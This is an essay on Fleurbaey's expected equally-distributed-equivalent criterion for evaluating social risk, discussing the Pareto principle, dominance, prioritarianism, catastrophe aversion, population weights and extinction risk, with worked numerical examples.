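Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, argues that people's complaints about a risky action should be discounted by the objective risk, not by a risk that only reflects what someone happens to know. On that view, unanimity about a gamble would keep its force if the risk were objective. Teresa can still appeal to dominance, because she knows that either result of the risky medicine will be worse, by her own standards, than the sure alternative. But in that case the appeal to the children's "true" interests adds little.

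Some critics would give up dominance instead. In *How to be an Ex-Post Egalitarian and an Ex-Ante Paretian*, Nissan-Rozen (2017) returns to Diamond's suggestion that rationality does not require dominance when someone is distributing goods among people. He argues for it from how a distributor should weigh reasons for action. An egalitarian who follows him can respect everyone's expectations, but must accept the verdict in Fleurbaey's climate example.

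The ex ante Pareto principle has its own difficulty. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that a person's prospects can depend on how the person is described, so the principle gives inconsistent results without limits on acceptable descriptions. In the coin flip, "Ann" and "Bob" each expect 2.1, while "whoever loses" can expect only 0. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* explores two ways of completing the definition and favours a "supervaluationist" one, on which, roughly, an option must be better under every acceptable description. If "whoever loses" is acceptable, the flip no longer counts as better for everyone. A defender of the principle can insist on proper names, but needs to justify that restriction.

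Allowing a few small exceptions to the Pareto principle would not let a social ranking be much more egalitarian. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a ranking that only slightly violates Pareto conditions of Harsanyi's kind remains close to a weighted sum. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, extend Harsanyi's approach to people who are unsure of their own tastes for risk, and weighted sums appear in their results too. Neither paper addresses the full-information argument, but they do suggest that a strongly egalitarian evaluator has to break with the Pareto principle openly, as Fleurbaey does.

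Hare (2016) gives the most direct defence of unanimity in *Should We Wish Well to All?*. Hare argues that it is fine to act in a person's expected interests when dealing with that person alone, and that dealing with many people one at a time can amount to dealing with a group. Suppose one lever replaces Ann's sure 2 with 4.2 on Heads and 0 on Tails, and a second lever does the same for Bob with the outcomes reversed. Pulling either lever is best in expectation for the one person it affects, but pulling both produces the coin flip that the EEDE rejects. A defender of the EEDE must then explain how pulling both can be wrong if each pull is fine.

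An evaluator who uses the EEDE has to object to the first pull, because Ann's gamble lowers the EEDE from 2 to 1.75 even while Bob still has a sure 2. The reply to Hare therefore depends on counting Bob's level against a gamble that does not affect him, which is where the criterion is most open to objection.

### People whom the choice does not affect

Suppose Ann can have a sure 2 or an even chance of 4.2 and 0. Bob's level is the same whatever she does. With rank weights of 2/3 for the worse off and 1/3 for the better off, the EEDE of the two options is:

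| Bob's level | Ann has a sure 2 | Ann takes the gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.70 | Gamble |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.70 | Sure 2 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 3.07 | Gamble |

When Bob is at 0 or 5, Ann's rank never changes, so the evaluator judges the gamble by her expectation. When Bob is at 2, her possible gain of 2.2 takes her above him and has a weight of 1/3, while her possible loss of 2 takes her below him and has a weight of 2/3. The evaluator rejects the gamble whenever Bob's level is between 0.2 and 3.8.

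The full-information argument does not help here, because the gamble gives the better distribution on Heads and the worse one on Tails, and the evaluator cannot say in advance which option full information would favour. Fleurbaey concedes that the evaluator learns almost nothing about the final distribution from Bob's presence.

An egalitarian may still think that people unaffected by a risk matter when evaluating it. *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey 2012) describes two children, Albert and Bob, whose impaired sight gives each a utility of 0.8. Albert's utility may, with equal probability, rise to 1 or fall by no more than that gain, while Bob's stays the same. Either result makes the two unequal, so if inequality is bad, the largest loss worth risking is smaller than if the evaluator considered Albert alone. With the weights above, it falls from 0.2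 to 0.1.

They then change the case so that Bob receives the possible gain and Albert still bears the possible loss. This is harder to justify to Albert, who now runs a risk for someone else's sake. Yet the levels in each state are the same as before, though different people have them, so an impartial EEDE gives both cases the same score. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey conclude that a concern for unequal outcomes alone cannot explain this difference in justifiability, but that adding a concern for unequal chances can. An evaluator who wants to respect the difference between one person's gamble and a trade-off between two people therefore has to include chances in the description of outcomes.

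The objection is harder to dismiss if Bob is dead. Only the dead face no risk, and it seems absurd that living people should have to learn how well their ancestors lived before deciding which risks to take. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson had already proposed a principle against this, which they called independence of the utilities of the dead. But leaving the dead out would make the evaluation depend on its date, because people keep dying. Fleurbaey calls this "a deep rationality failure".

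### The clash behind Theorem 4

Fleurbaey turns the objection into an axiom, Weak Pareto for Subgroup Equal Risk (Axiom 9). Suppose the members of a subgroup all have the same well-being as one another in each state, and everyone else faces no risk and is unaffected. If a change raises the subgroup's expected well-being, it is an improvement. Unlike the full Pareto principle, this never endorses a gamble that is sure to create losers within the group taking it. It looks hard to refuse, but it conflicts with dominance and even a slight aversion to inequality. A fair coin decides the state in these three prospects:

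| Prospect | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ann's gamble | 4.01, 2 | 0.01, 2 |
| Shared gamble | 2.99, 2.99 | 0.99, 0.99 |

Ann expects 2.01 from her gamble and Bob is unaffected, so by the axiom her gamble is better than the sure 2. The sure 2 is better than the shared gamble, because both expect only 1.99 from the shared gamble. Ann's gamble is therefore better than the shared one.

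In each state, the shared gamble gives 0.03 less total well-being than Ann's gamble but complete equality. With the square root, the EDE of Ann's gamble is 2.92 on Heads and 0.57 on Tails, against 2.99 and 0.99 for the shared gamble. The shared gamble has the better outcome in both states, so by dominance it is at least as good, which contradicts the previous result. These numbers may not produce the contradiction for someone with a much weaker aversion to inequality, but a version with a margin smaller than 0.01 would.

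Theorem 4 states what is left. Hold Bob's level fixed and let Ann alone take a risk. By the axiom, her gamble is worth as much as her expected well-being for certain, give or take an arbitrarily small margin. By Theorem 1, the value of a prospect is its expected EDE. Both can be true only if the EDE rises in a straight line as Ann's well-being rises, and the same goes for Bob. The most general formula with this property is

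EDE = a + b × Ann + c × Bob + d × Ann × Bob

When both people are at the same level x, the EDE must also be x, so a and d are zero and b + c = 1. This leaves a weighted average. With more people, risks shared by larger subgroups eliminate the products in the same way. The weights cannot be negative, and they are equal if the evaluator is impartial.

This result is stronger than Harsanyi's because it needs only dominance and a very restricted Pareto principle. Fleurbaey shows that aversion to inequality between generations disappears even if the axiom is limited to cases in which the unaffected people are past generations.

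### Fleurbaey's four replies

"There is probably no easy answer to this challenge", Fleurbaey writes, but he offers four considerations that may soften it.

He first denies that it is strange to care about inequality with past generations. With rank weights, the criterion calls for caution only when bad luck could leave future people worse off than their ancestors. This resembles familiar principles of sustainability, but the resemblance gives less support than he suggests. If the ancestors were at 0 instead of 2, the evaluator would approve Ann's gamble, although she could end up just as badly off. Someone who worries about sustainability may well care about how badly off future people could be, not how they would compare with their ancestors.

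Fleurbaey also argues that an unaffected person provides some information. Under leximin, if Bob is moderately well off, the evaluator knows that the worst-off person's level cannot be higher than Bob's and may be lower. Ann ignores this when she looks only at her own gains and losses. But this information matters only to someone who already thinks that Ann's gains count for less once she is better off than Bob, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks Bob is irrelevant.

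He also argues, on practical grounds, that leaving out the dead produces a serious inconsistency only for detailed plans whose effects fall entirely on future generations, and that such plans are rare because nearly every decision also affects people now alive. This may reassure a government, but it does not remove the inconsistency. It also does not address unaffected people who are alive, such as the inhabitants of a distant country.

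Finally, ranking prospects is different from forbidding them. Preventing Ann from gambling might itself lower well-being. If it left both people at 1.6, the evaluator would let her gamble, because the gamble is worth 1.7 with Bob at 2. An inequality-averse evaluator can therefore tolerate a lot of risk-taking. But if both people could have a sure 2 without any such loss, the evaluator would still rank that above the gamble, even though the gamble is better for Ann and makes no difference to Bob.

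The appeal to sustainability is the most important of the four because it gives a reason for comparing the living with the dead. The others only make the objection less serious.

### How much separability can be kept

In *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013) require only that the evaluator ignore how well off the dead were, not that the evaluator follow a subgroup's expectations. They show that an EEDE with this property is either utilitarian or has a special multiplicative form. The multiplicative form allows any degree of inequality aversion, but only if well-being stays within certain limits.

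Under the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product of their levels, Bob's level cannot change the order of Ann's options if it is fixed and positive, because it multiplies the value of both by the same factor. The EEDE of her gamble between 4.2 and 0 is then about 72% of the EEDE of the sure 2, whatever Bob's level, so the evaluator always rejects the gamble. If Ann were the only person who had ever lived, however, the EEDE would be her expected well-being, and the gamble would win by 2.1 to 2. The ranking can therefore depend on whether Bob ever lived, even though it doesn't depend on how well he lived.

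### The prioritarian alternative

Standard ex post prioritarians can ignore Bob. Under Adler and Sanchirico's criterion with the square root, Ann's gamble scores 1.02 and the sure 2 scores 1.41, and Bob adds the same amount to both scores.

That is an advantage, but Theorem 4 does not support these prioritarians. They violate Axiom 9 too, and would refuse the gamble on Ann's behalf even if she were alone in the world. Ex ante egalitarians can satisfy the axiom but violate dominance. The theorem therefore counts against every form of inequality aversion and favors only utilitarianism.

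Alexandrie shows more exactly which principles prioritarians have to choose between. His principle of Risky Non-Antiegalitarianism compares a prospect that guarantees complete equality and gives everyone the same expected well-being with one that guarantees inequality and gives people different levels of expected well-being. Under this principle, the equal prospect is better if everyone's expected well-being is higher in it. The EEDE satisfies the principle, while standard ex post prioritarianism violates it, as Ord's case showed. But the EEDE violates Anteriority, which makes two prospects equally good if each person has the same chance of each level of well-being in both.

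A prioritarian who ranks riskless outcomes in the usual way cannot accept both principles, given continuity and indifference between prospects that offer the same chances of equally good outcomes. By Anteriority, a coin flip between (0, 0) and (2, 2) is as good as a coin flip between (0, 2) and (2, 0). The second flip is as good as (0, 2) for certain, because an impartial evaluator does not care who gets 0 and who gets 2. Any prioritarian will think (0, 2) worse than a certain (1 − ε, 1 − δ), for small enough, unequal ε and δ. So this slightly unequal outcome is better than the first flip, even though that flip guarantees equality and gives both people a higher expectation.

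The philosopher David McCarthy defends Anteriority as part of what prioritarianism means. He argues that if it does not matter how people fare relative to one another, it should not matter whether their luck coincides. Fleurbaey has pointed out that the shared gamble also offers a chance that nobody ends up badly off, which could matter to someone who does not care how people compare. Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug defend the standard view more bluntly, arguing that a case about inequality should not trouble prioritarians because they give inequality no weight in itself. Alexandrie answers that a utilitarian could dismiss every objection about distribution in the same way.

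He calls the choice a debate among prioritarians, which seems right. Those who became prioritarians because they wanted each person's life assessed separately have reason to keep Anteriority and accept Ord's case. The EEDE better suits those who did so because they preferred more equal distributions.

### When people differ in their attitudes to risk

So far both sides have taken the well-being numbers for granted. Fleurbaey's framework uses the same numbers to compare people and to measure each person's interest in a gamble. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber 2022) shows that numbers suited to one of these uses may not suit the other.

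No ranking of how well off people are can satisfy all three of the following principles. The first is dominance. The second is that an evaluator should respect a person's own attitude to risk when comparing gambles for that person. The third is that attitudes to risk are irrelevant where there is no risk, so two people with the same income and the same preferences among sure options are equally well off.

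An example with money shows why. Cara is cautious and values gambles by the expected square root of income, while Dan values them by expected income. Each can have either a gamble with equal chances of $10,000 and $40,000 or a sure $22,500. Cara finds the two options equally good, but Dan prefers the gamble, which is worth $25,000 to him. If both took the gamble and got the same result, they would be equally well off either way, so by dominance they are equally well off facing it. They are also equally well off with a sure $22,500. Since Cara's two options are equally good, Dan's must be too, which contradicts his preference for the gamble.

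An evaluator can avoid the problem by giving up dominance and comparing people by the sure income that each would find as good as their gamble. The 2020 working paper gives an example against this approach. Cara will have $10,000 or $40,000, depending on the state of the world, and Dan will have $9,000 or $37,000. Cara will have more than Dan in either state, but she finds her gamble as good as a sure $22,500 and he finds his as good as a sure $23,000, so Dan counts as better off. A government that compared people this way might plan to educate future people to be less cautious, even though the cost would certainly leave them poorer, and then cancel the programme once it knew the state of the world.

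Fleurbaey and Zuber think the other two escapes are more reasonable. An evaluator can let attitudes to risk affect comparisons between people even where there is no risk. This treats caution as a burden, so Cara counts as worse off than Dan on the same income. Or the evaluator can apply a common utility function to everyone and ignore their attitudes to risk, which may expose very cautious people to gambles they would hate.

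The puzzle also applies to the EEDE, because a version of it holds for whole societies when Pareto for equal risk replaces respect for one person's attitude. In *Fair management of social risk*, Zuber and Fleurbaey (2017) combined fair comparisons that ignore attitudes to risk with a weak version of Harsanyi's theorem. The evaluator finds, for each state, an equal allocation that is as good as the actual one, and then adds up people's expected utilities from these equal allocations. This method works for a fixed population with fixed preferences, but by their own account the puzzle seriously undermines it once preferences or the population can change.

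Fleurbaey and Zuber came to the puzzle through a question of that kind, when they wanted to assess sustainability without knowing whether future generations will care more about the environment than people do now or will adapt to a degraded one. An evaluator who wants to use the EEDE in this case must first choose one of the two ways to avoid the puzzle. If the choice is a common utility function, Fleurbaey and Zuber know of no theory for determining which function would be reasonable.

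## What the criterion implies for catastrophes and extinction

The EEDE depends on how people's risks are correlated, so it can rank one disaster as worse than another even if both have the same expected number of deaths. Fleurbaey compares three hazards that threaten two people, each with one expected death. In the first, exactly one person dies, and each is equally likely to be the victim. In the second, each person has an independent one-in-two chance of dying. In the third, either both die or both live, with equal probability.

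His formulas cover a population of any size. Suppose these two people are the whole population, φ is the square root, a full life is worth 4 and a life cut short is worth 0. The formulas then give these losses:

| Hazard | Chance that someone dies | Expected loss of EDE |
|---|---|---|
| One dies for sure | 100% | 3 |
| Independent risks | 75% | 2.5 |
| Both die or neither does | 50% | 2 |

Utilitarians, ex ante egalitarians and standard ex post prioritarians all rank the three hazards equally. Fleurbaey thinks this is a fault, because a hazard that is certain to kill someone seems less acceptable than one that may kill no one.

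The order in the table comes from the last step in computing the EDE, which is squaring the average square root of well-being. That average is 2 with no deaths, 1 with one death and 0 with two, so each death lowers it by the same amount. Squaring gives EDEs of 4, 1 and 0. The first death therefore lowers the EDE by 3 and the second by only 1, so the expected loss is smaller when deaths come together.

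Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call this attitude catastrophe acceptance, meaning that the evaluator prefers the more spread-out distribution of death tolls for a given expected number of deaths. Catastrophe aversion is the opposite preference. They show that an evaluator accepts catastrophes if the function applied to the average of φ(u) is convex, so that its slope increases, and is averse to them if it is concave. The EDE applies the inverse of φ, which is convex whenever φ is concave. Anyone who uses this formula to express aversion to inequality therefore also accepts catastrophes. Rank weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give the same order, with losses of 2.67, 2.33 and 2.

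The gap is wider in a large population. If a share s of the population dies, the square-root EDE falls from 4 to 4(1 − s)². Among a million people, one certain death lowers the EDE by about 8 millionths. A one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies also has one expected death, but it lowers the expected EDE by only 4 millionths, so that expected death counts half as much. Fleurbaey does not calculate this ratio, but it follows from his formula. It depends on the numbers chosen, and rises to three-quarters if a life cut short is worth 1 instead of 0.

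### The case for catastrophe aversion

Rheinberger and Treich quote a thought experiment by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein about three environmental problems. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has an even chance of killing 400, and the third will certainly kill 200. Each has 200 expected deaths. Sunstein would give priority to the first, because losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population, seems far more than a million times as bad as losing 200. The EEDE ranks the three in the opposite order, with the 200 certain deaths as the worst. With the square-root function and death assigned a well-being of 0, an expected death in the first problem counts about two-thirds as much as one in the third.

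Fleurbaey replies that catastrophe avoidance seems attractive only because a catastrophe for one generation may endanger the next. In his framework the population includes everyone relevant, including future generations, so the table of well-being must already include any harm to them. The risk to later generations probably explains part of Sunstein's judgement, since a country that lost two-thirds of its people might not recover. Fleurbaey's reply is less effective against someone who would still fear the large disaster more if it had no further consequences.

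Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, developed a welfare function that can express this fear:

U = (1/ε) × [1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂) … (1 − εuₙ)]

A positive ε makes the evaluator catastrophe-averse. With ε = 1/8, two full lives are worth 6, one is worth 4 and none is worth 0. The expected losses from the three hazards are then 2, 2.5 and 3, which ranks them in the opposite order from the EEDE. The function follows individual expectations when people's risks are independent, but it can depart from them when everyone is certain to have the same outcome as everyone else, which is when the EEDE follows them.

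Bommier and Zuber designed the function for generations that may never exist, where its aversion to catastrophe surprisingly leads the planner to give later generations less weight. If the world has a probability p of ending in each period, and every generation has the same well-being u, the planner discounts the future at a rate of p + (1 − p)εu. With p at 0.1% and εu at 2%, the rate is about 2.1%. It stays near 2% however small p becomes, because a less likely end of the world comes later on average and so puts more people at stake. The planner also wants to avoid a future in which a few early generations make sacrifices for descendants who never exist. Bommier and Zuber acknowledge that a catastrophe-averse planner would sacrifice the last generation for certain rather than give the last two an even chance of existing.

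### Equal risks and large disasters

In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that avoiding catastrophes conflicts with distributing risk equally if people's risks are independent. Suppose a planner must divide one expected death between Ann and Bob. If Ann bears all the risk, exactly one person dies. If they share it equally, there is a one-in-four chance that both die. A catastrophe-averse planner therefore puts the whole risk on Ann.

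Fleurbaey sides with Keeney against concentrating risk, and the EEDE ranks the shared risk higher, with a loss of 2.5 against 3 for the concentrated risk. But it does so because the concentrated risk leads to an unequal result. The loss is also 3 if a fair draw picks the victim, so the unfairness of choosing Ann in advance makes no difference unless the evaluator includes people's chances in the description of the outcome.

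The fair draw also shows why Keeney's result needs independent risks, since Ann and Bob face equal risks and yet exactly one of them dies. In *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) study planners who do not know how the risks are related. In one example, a planner has three buildings in an earthquake zone and enough money to protect two completely. If the planner does that, exactly one building collapses. If the planner divides the money equally, each building has a one-in-three chance of collapse, but the total is uncertain because exactly one might always collapse, or there might be a one-in-three chance of losing all three. Blanchet and colleagues prove that, in Keeney's model, more equal protection always means more uncertainty about the total. A planner who guards against the worst possible correlation therefore faces Keeney's conflict again.

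### What people say in surveys

Rheinberger and Treich found more evidence for catastrophe acceptance than for catastrophe aversion in studies of choices about other people's lives. In 1984 Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%. In 1995 Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

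A 1982 study led by Max Hammerton suggests the opposite. Of 118 people, 100 approved of sacrificing one anonymous person to save 99 others, when the alternative was for each of them to face an independent one-in-a-hundred risk of death. In a later replication, however, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

These results give the EEDE only modest support. The choices were hypothetical, and wording can reverse the answers. Most of the studies used scenarios with fewer than 1,000 deaths. People may also prefer to prevent small accidents because they cannot take in large losses, which psychologists call psychophysical numbing, and this would explain the answers without justifying them. Bommier and Zuber cite Keeney for evidence that many people favour catastrophe avoidance when the risk is as large as the end of the world.

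### When the number of people can change

Fleurbaey's reply to catastrophe aversion assumes that the same people exist whatever happens. After an extinction, later people are not badly off, because they never exist. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2015), in *Discounting, beyond Utilitarianism*, extend the criterion to such cases by maximising the expected value of

V = α(n) × (EDE − c)

Here n is the number of people who ever live, and the EDE covers all of them. When everyone is equally well off, adding people at the same level is an improvement if that level is above c, makes no difference if it equals c, and makes things worse if it is below c. The weight α(n) determines how much population size matters.

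Suppose humanity will number either 10¹¹ people in total, if it dies out soon, or 10¹⁶ if it survives. If all lives are equally good and c = 0, the value of the longer history depends entirely on α:

| α(n) | Value of 10¹⁶ people relative to 10¹¹ | Meets the conditions on α |
|---|---|---|
| n | 100,000 times | No |
| √n | about 316 times | Yes |
| n / (n + 10¹¹) | about 2 times | Yes |
| constant | the same | No |

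Fleurbaey and Zuber derive the conditions from two axioms about population size. Their five other axioms alone would allow all four weights. The first population axiom gives c the role just described and requires α to rise with n, which excludes a constant. The second requires the neutral level, the well-being an extra person must have for the addition to be neutral, to be higher when existing people are better off. The idea is that richer societies have higher standards for new lives. This requires α(n)/n to fall as n grows. With α = n and aversion to inequality, the neutral level would instead rise as existing people became worse off, whenever they were below c.

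That leaves a very wide range. Fleurbaey and Zuber note that a weight with an upper limit, such as the third one in the table, avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The square root does not avoid it. Someone who rejects that conclusion therefore has a reason to choose a weight that gives human survival much less value.

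The table also assumes that later lives are no better than earlier ones. If the first 10¹¹ people are at 1 and all later people are at 4, survival raises the square-root EDE from 1 to almost 4. Survival is then worth nearly four times as much as extinction, even with a constant α.

The square-root weight also brings back a form of catastrophe aversion. Suppose all generations are equally large and equally well off. Two generations for certain are worth √2, about 1.41, while an even chance of one or three is worth (1 + √3)/2, about 1.37. The evaluator would rather lose the third generation for certain than take an even chance of losing both the second and third, the same verdict that was awkward for Bommier and Zuber. So the evaluator can accept all-or-none risks to people who exist in any case and still be averse to risk about how many people will ever exist. A hazard that could end humanity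 involves both kinds of risk.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that, under certain assumptions, society should give absolute priority to future consumption. His "dismal theorem" relies on a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its severity increases. Because an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less, the expected value of a unit delivered to the future is infinite if the tail is fat enough. This would justify any sacrifice today.

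Under the EEDE, the value of a benefit to one person depends on how everyone else is doing in the same state. Suppose Ann is at 1 and receives a small gain. With the square root, the gain raises the EDE by half its size if Bob is also at 1, but by its full size if Bob is at 9. Helping one badly off person therefore counts for less when everyone else is badly off too.

Fleurbaey and Zuber give an example in which this effect outweighs the fat tail. In it, the population is known, everyone in a generation consumes the same amount, φ is the logarithm, and consumption grows or shrinks at a single unknown rate for the whole future. The value of a future benefit is finite if the planning horizon is long enough. If utility is the square root of consumption, one plausible choice, the horizon must be about four times as far away as the people who benefit. If the growth rate is equally likely to lie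 anywhere between a very negative number and some maximum, the discount rate approaches that maximum. The evaluator then cares mainly about the best futures, which is the reverse of Weitzman's conclusion.

They acknowledge that this may seem disturbing but stress that it depends on a very special comparison between helping a poor person in a thriving society and helping one in a ruined society. Most policies affect many people. Flood protection helps many badly off people in a disaster, so it may still be worth more than a transport project that is useful in good times. The dismal result also remains possible if the EDE is nearly the same in every state, for example because many people are poor in all of them. The example shows that Weitzman's theorem depends on the welfare function, but it is a weak reason to neglect disasters.

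### Inequality aversion and the risk of extinction

*Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2017) includes extinction in a model of the climate and the economy. Fleurbaey is a co-author, but the paper does not use the EEDE. It uses the expected value of average utility from consumption, measured from a threshold, multiplied by n raised to a power β. This is average utilitarianism when β = 0 and total utilitarianism when β = 1, while β = 0.5 gives population size the same weight as √n does above. Inequality aversion, η, determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer.

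The model has a background extinction risk of one in a thousand per year, which rises with each degree of warming above 1 °C. Méjean and colleagues compare business as usual with policies that limit warming to 3 °C or 2 °C. With η at 1.5 and an added annual risk of one in ten million per degree, the 2 °C policy is best only when β is 0.9 or above. If the added risk is one in a million, that policy is best for every β they tested from 0.4 upwards. At one in 100,000, the policy is best whatever the value of β.

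Greater inequality aversion (a higher η) has two opposite effects. Future people are richer in the model, so a higher η reduces the value of their lives above the threshold, and therefore the benefit of preventing extinction. But it also reduces the welfare lost when people give up consumption to limit warming. The first effect usually dominates. For instance, with an added risk of one in 100,000 and β = 0, raising η from 1.5 to 2.5 changes the best policy from 2 °C to 3 °C. In some other cases, a higher η favours the stricter policy. There is little reason for confidence in the exact thresholds, since Méjean and colleagues say the background risk has little if any empirical basis.

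### Arguments for putting extinction risk first

Longtermists, who give priority to improving the far future, often argue that preventing extinction should come first because so many people could live later that even a tiny reduction in the risk has enormous expected value. Because the EEDE is an expectation, it does not block this argument by discounting small probabilities. Cutting the risk by two in a billion is worth twice as much as cutting it by one in a billion.

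The choice of α affects how much survival is worth compared with benefits to people alive now. Suppose there is a 10% chance of early extinction, with 10¹¹ people in total, and a 90% chance that humanity reaches 10¹⁶. Everyone is equally well off, and c = 0. Fleurbaey and Zuber do not make this comparison, but their formula gives the benefit to present people that would be as good as cutting the extinction risk by one in a billion. With α = n, that benefit is about 10 million lifetimes' worth of well-being, spread thinly over many people. It is about 300,000 lifetimes with α = √n, about 1,000 with the weight that levels off, and zero with a constant weight.

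These figures fall more slowly than the values in the earlier table. Replacing n with √n makes the longer history 316 times less valuable relative to the shorter one, but it reduces the equivalent benefit by a factor of only about 33, because each person's well-being has a weight of α(n)/n, which also shrinks in a large population. A longtermist can therefore accept either of the permitted weights and still have a strong case, if a one-in-a-billion reduction is cheap enough. The case disappears only as α approaches a constant.

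Extreme inequality aversion is a more serious threat to it. Suppose an evaluator's φ is so concave that the EDE stays close to the worst life ever lived, and that life was below c. Then EDE − c is negative, and multiplying it by a larger α(n) makes the total worse. Since nobody can now improve that life, this evaluator would count a longer human history as a loss even if all later lives were excellent. With a moderately concave φ, good future lives would eventually raise the EDE above c.

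Recent economic models of extinction give another reason why the population weight matters. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds up the expected utility of everyone who will ever live, and the total is finite only if extinction risk outweighs population growth. If the population grows by 0.15% a year and the annual extinction risk is 0.1%, the total is infinite, so policies can no longer be compared by expected value. If all lives were equally good and the population weight were √n, the total would be finite at those rates, but not if growth exceeded about 0.2%. A weight with an upper limit keeps the total finite at any growth rate, provided well-being is also bounded. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models extinction caused by advanced AI, allows population weights ranging from the average view to the total view. Neither model uses an equally distributed equivalent.
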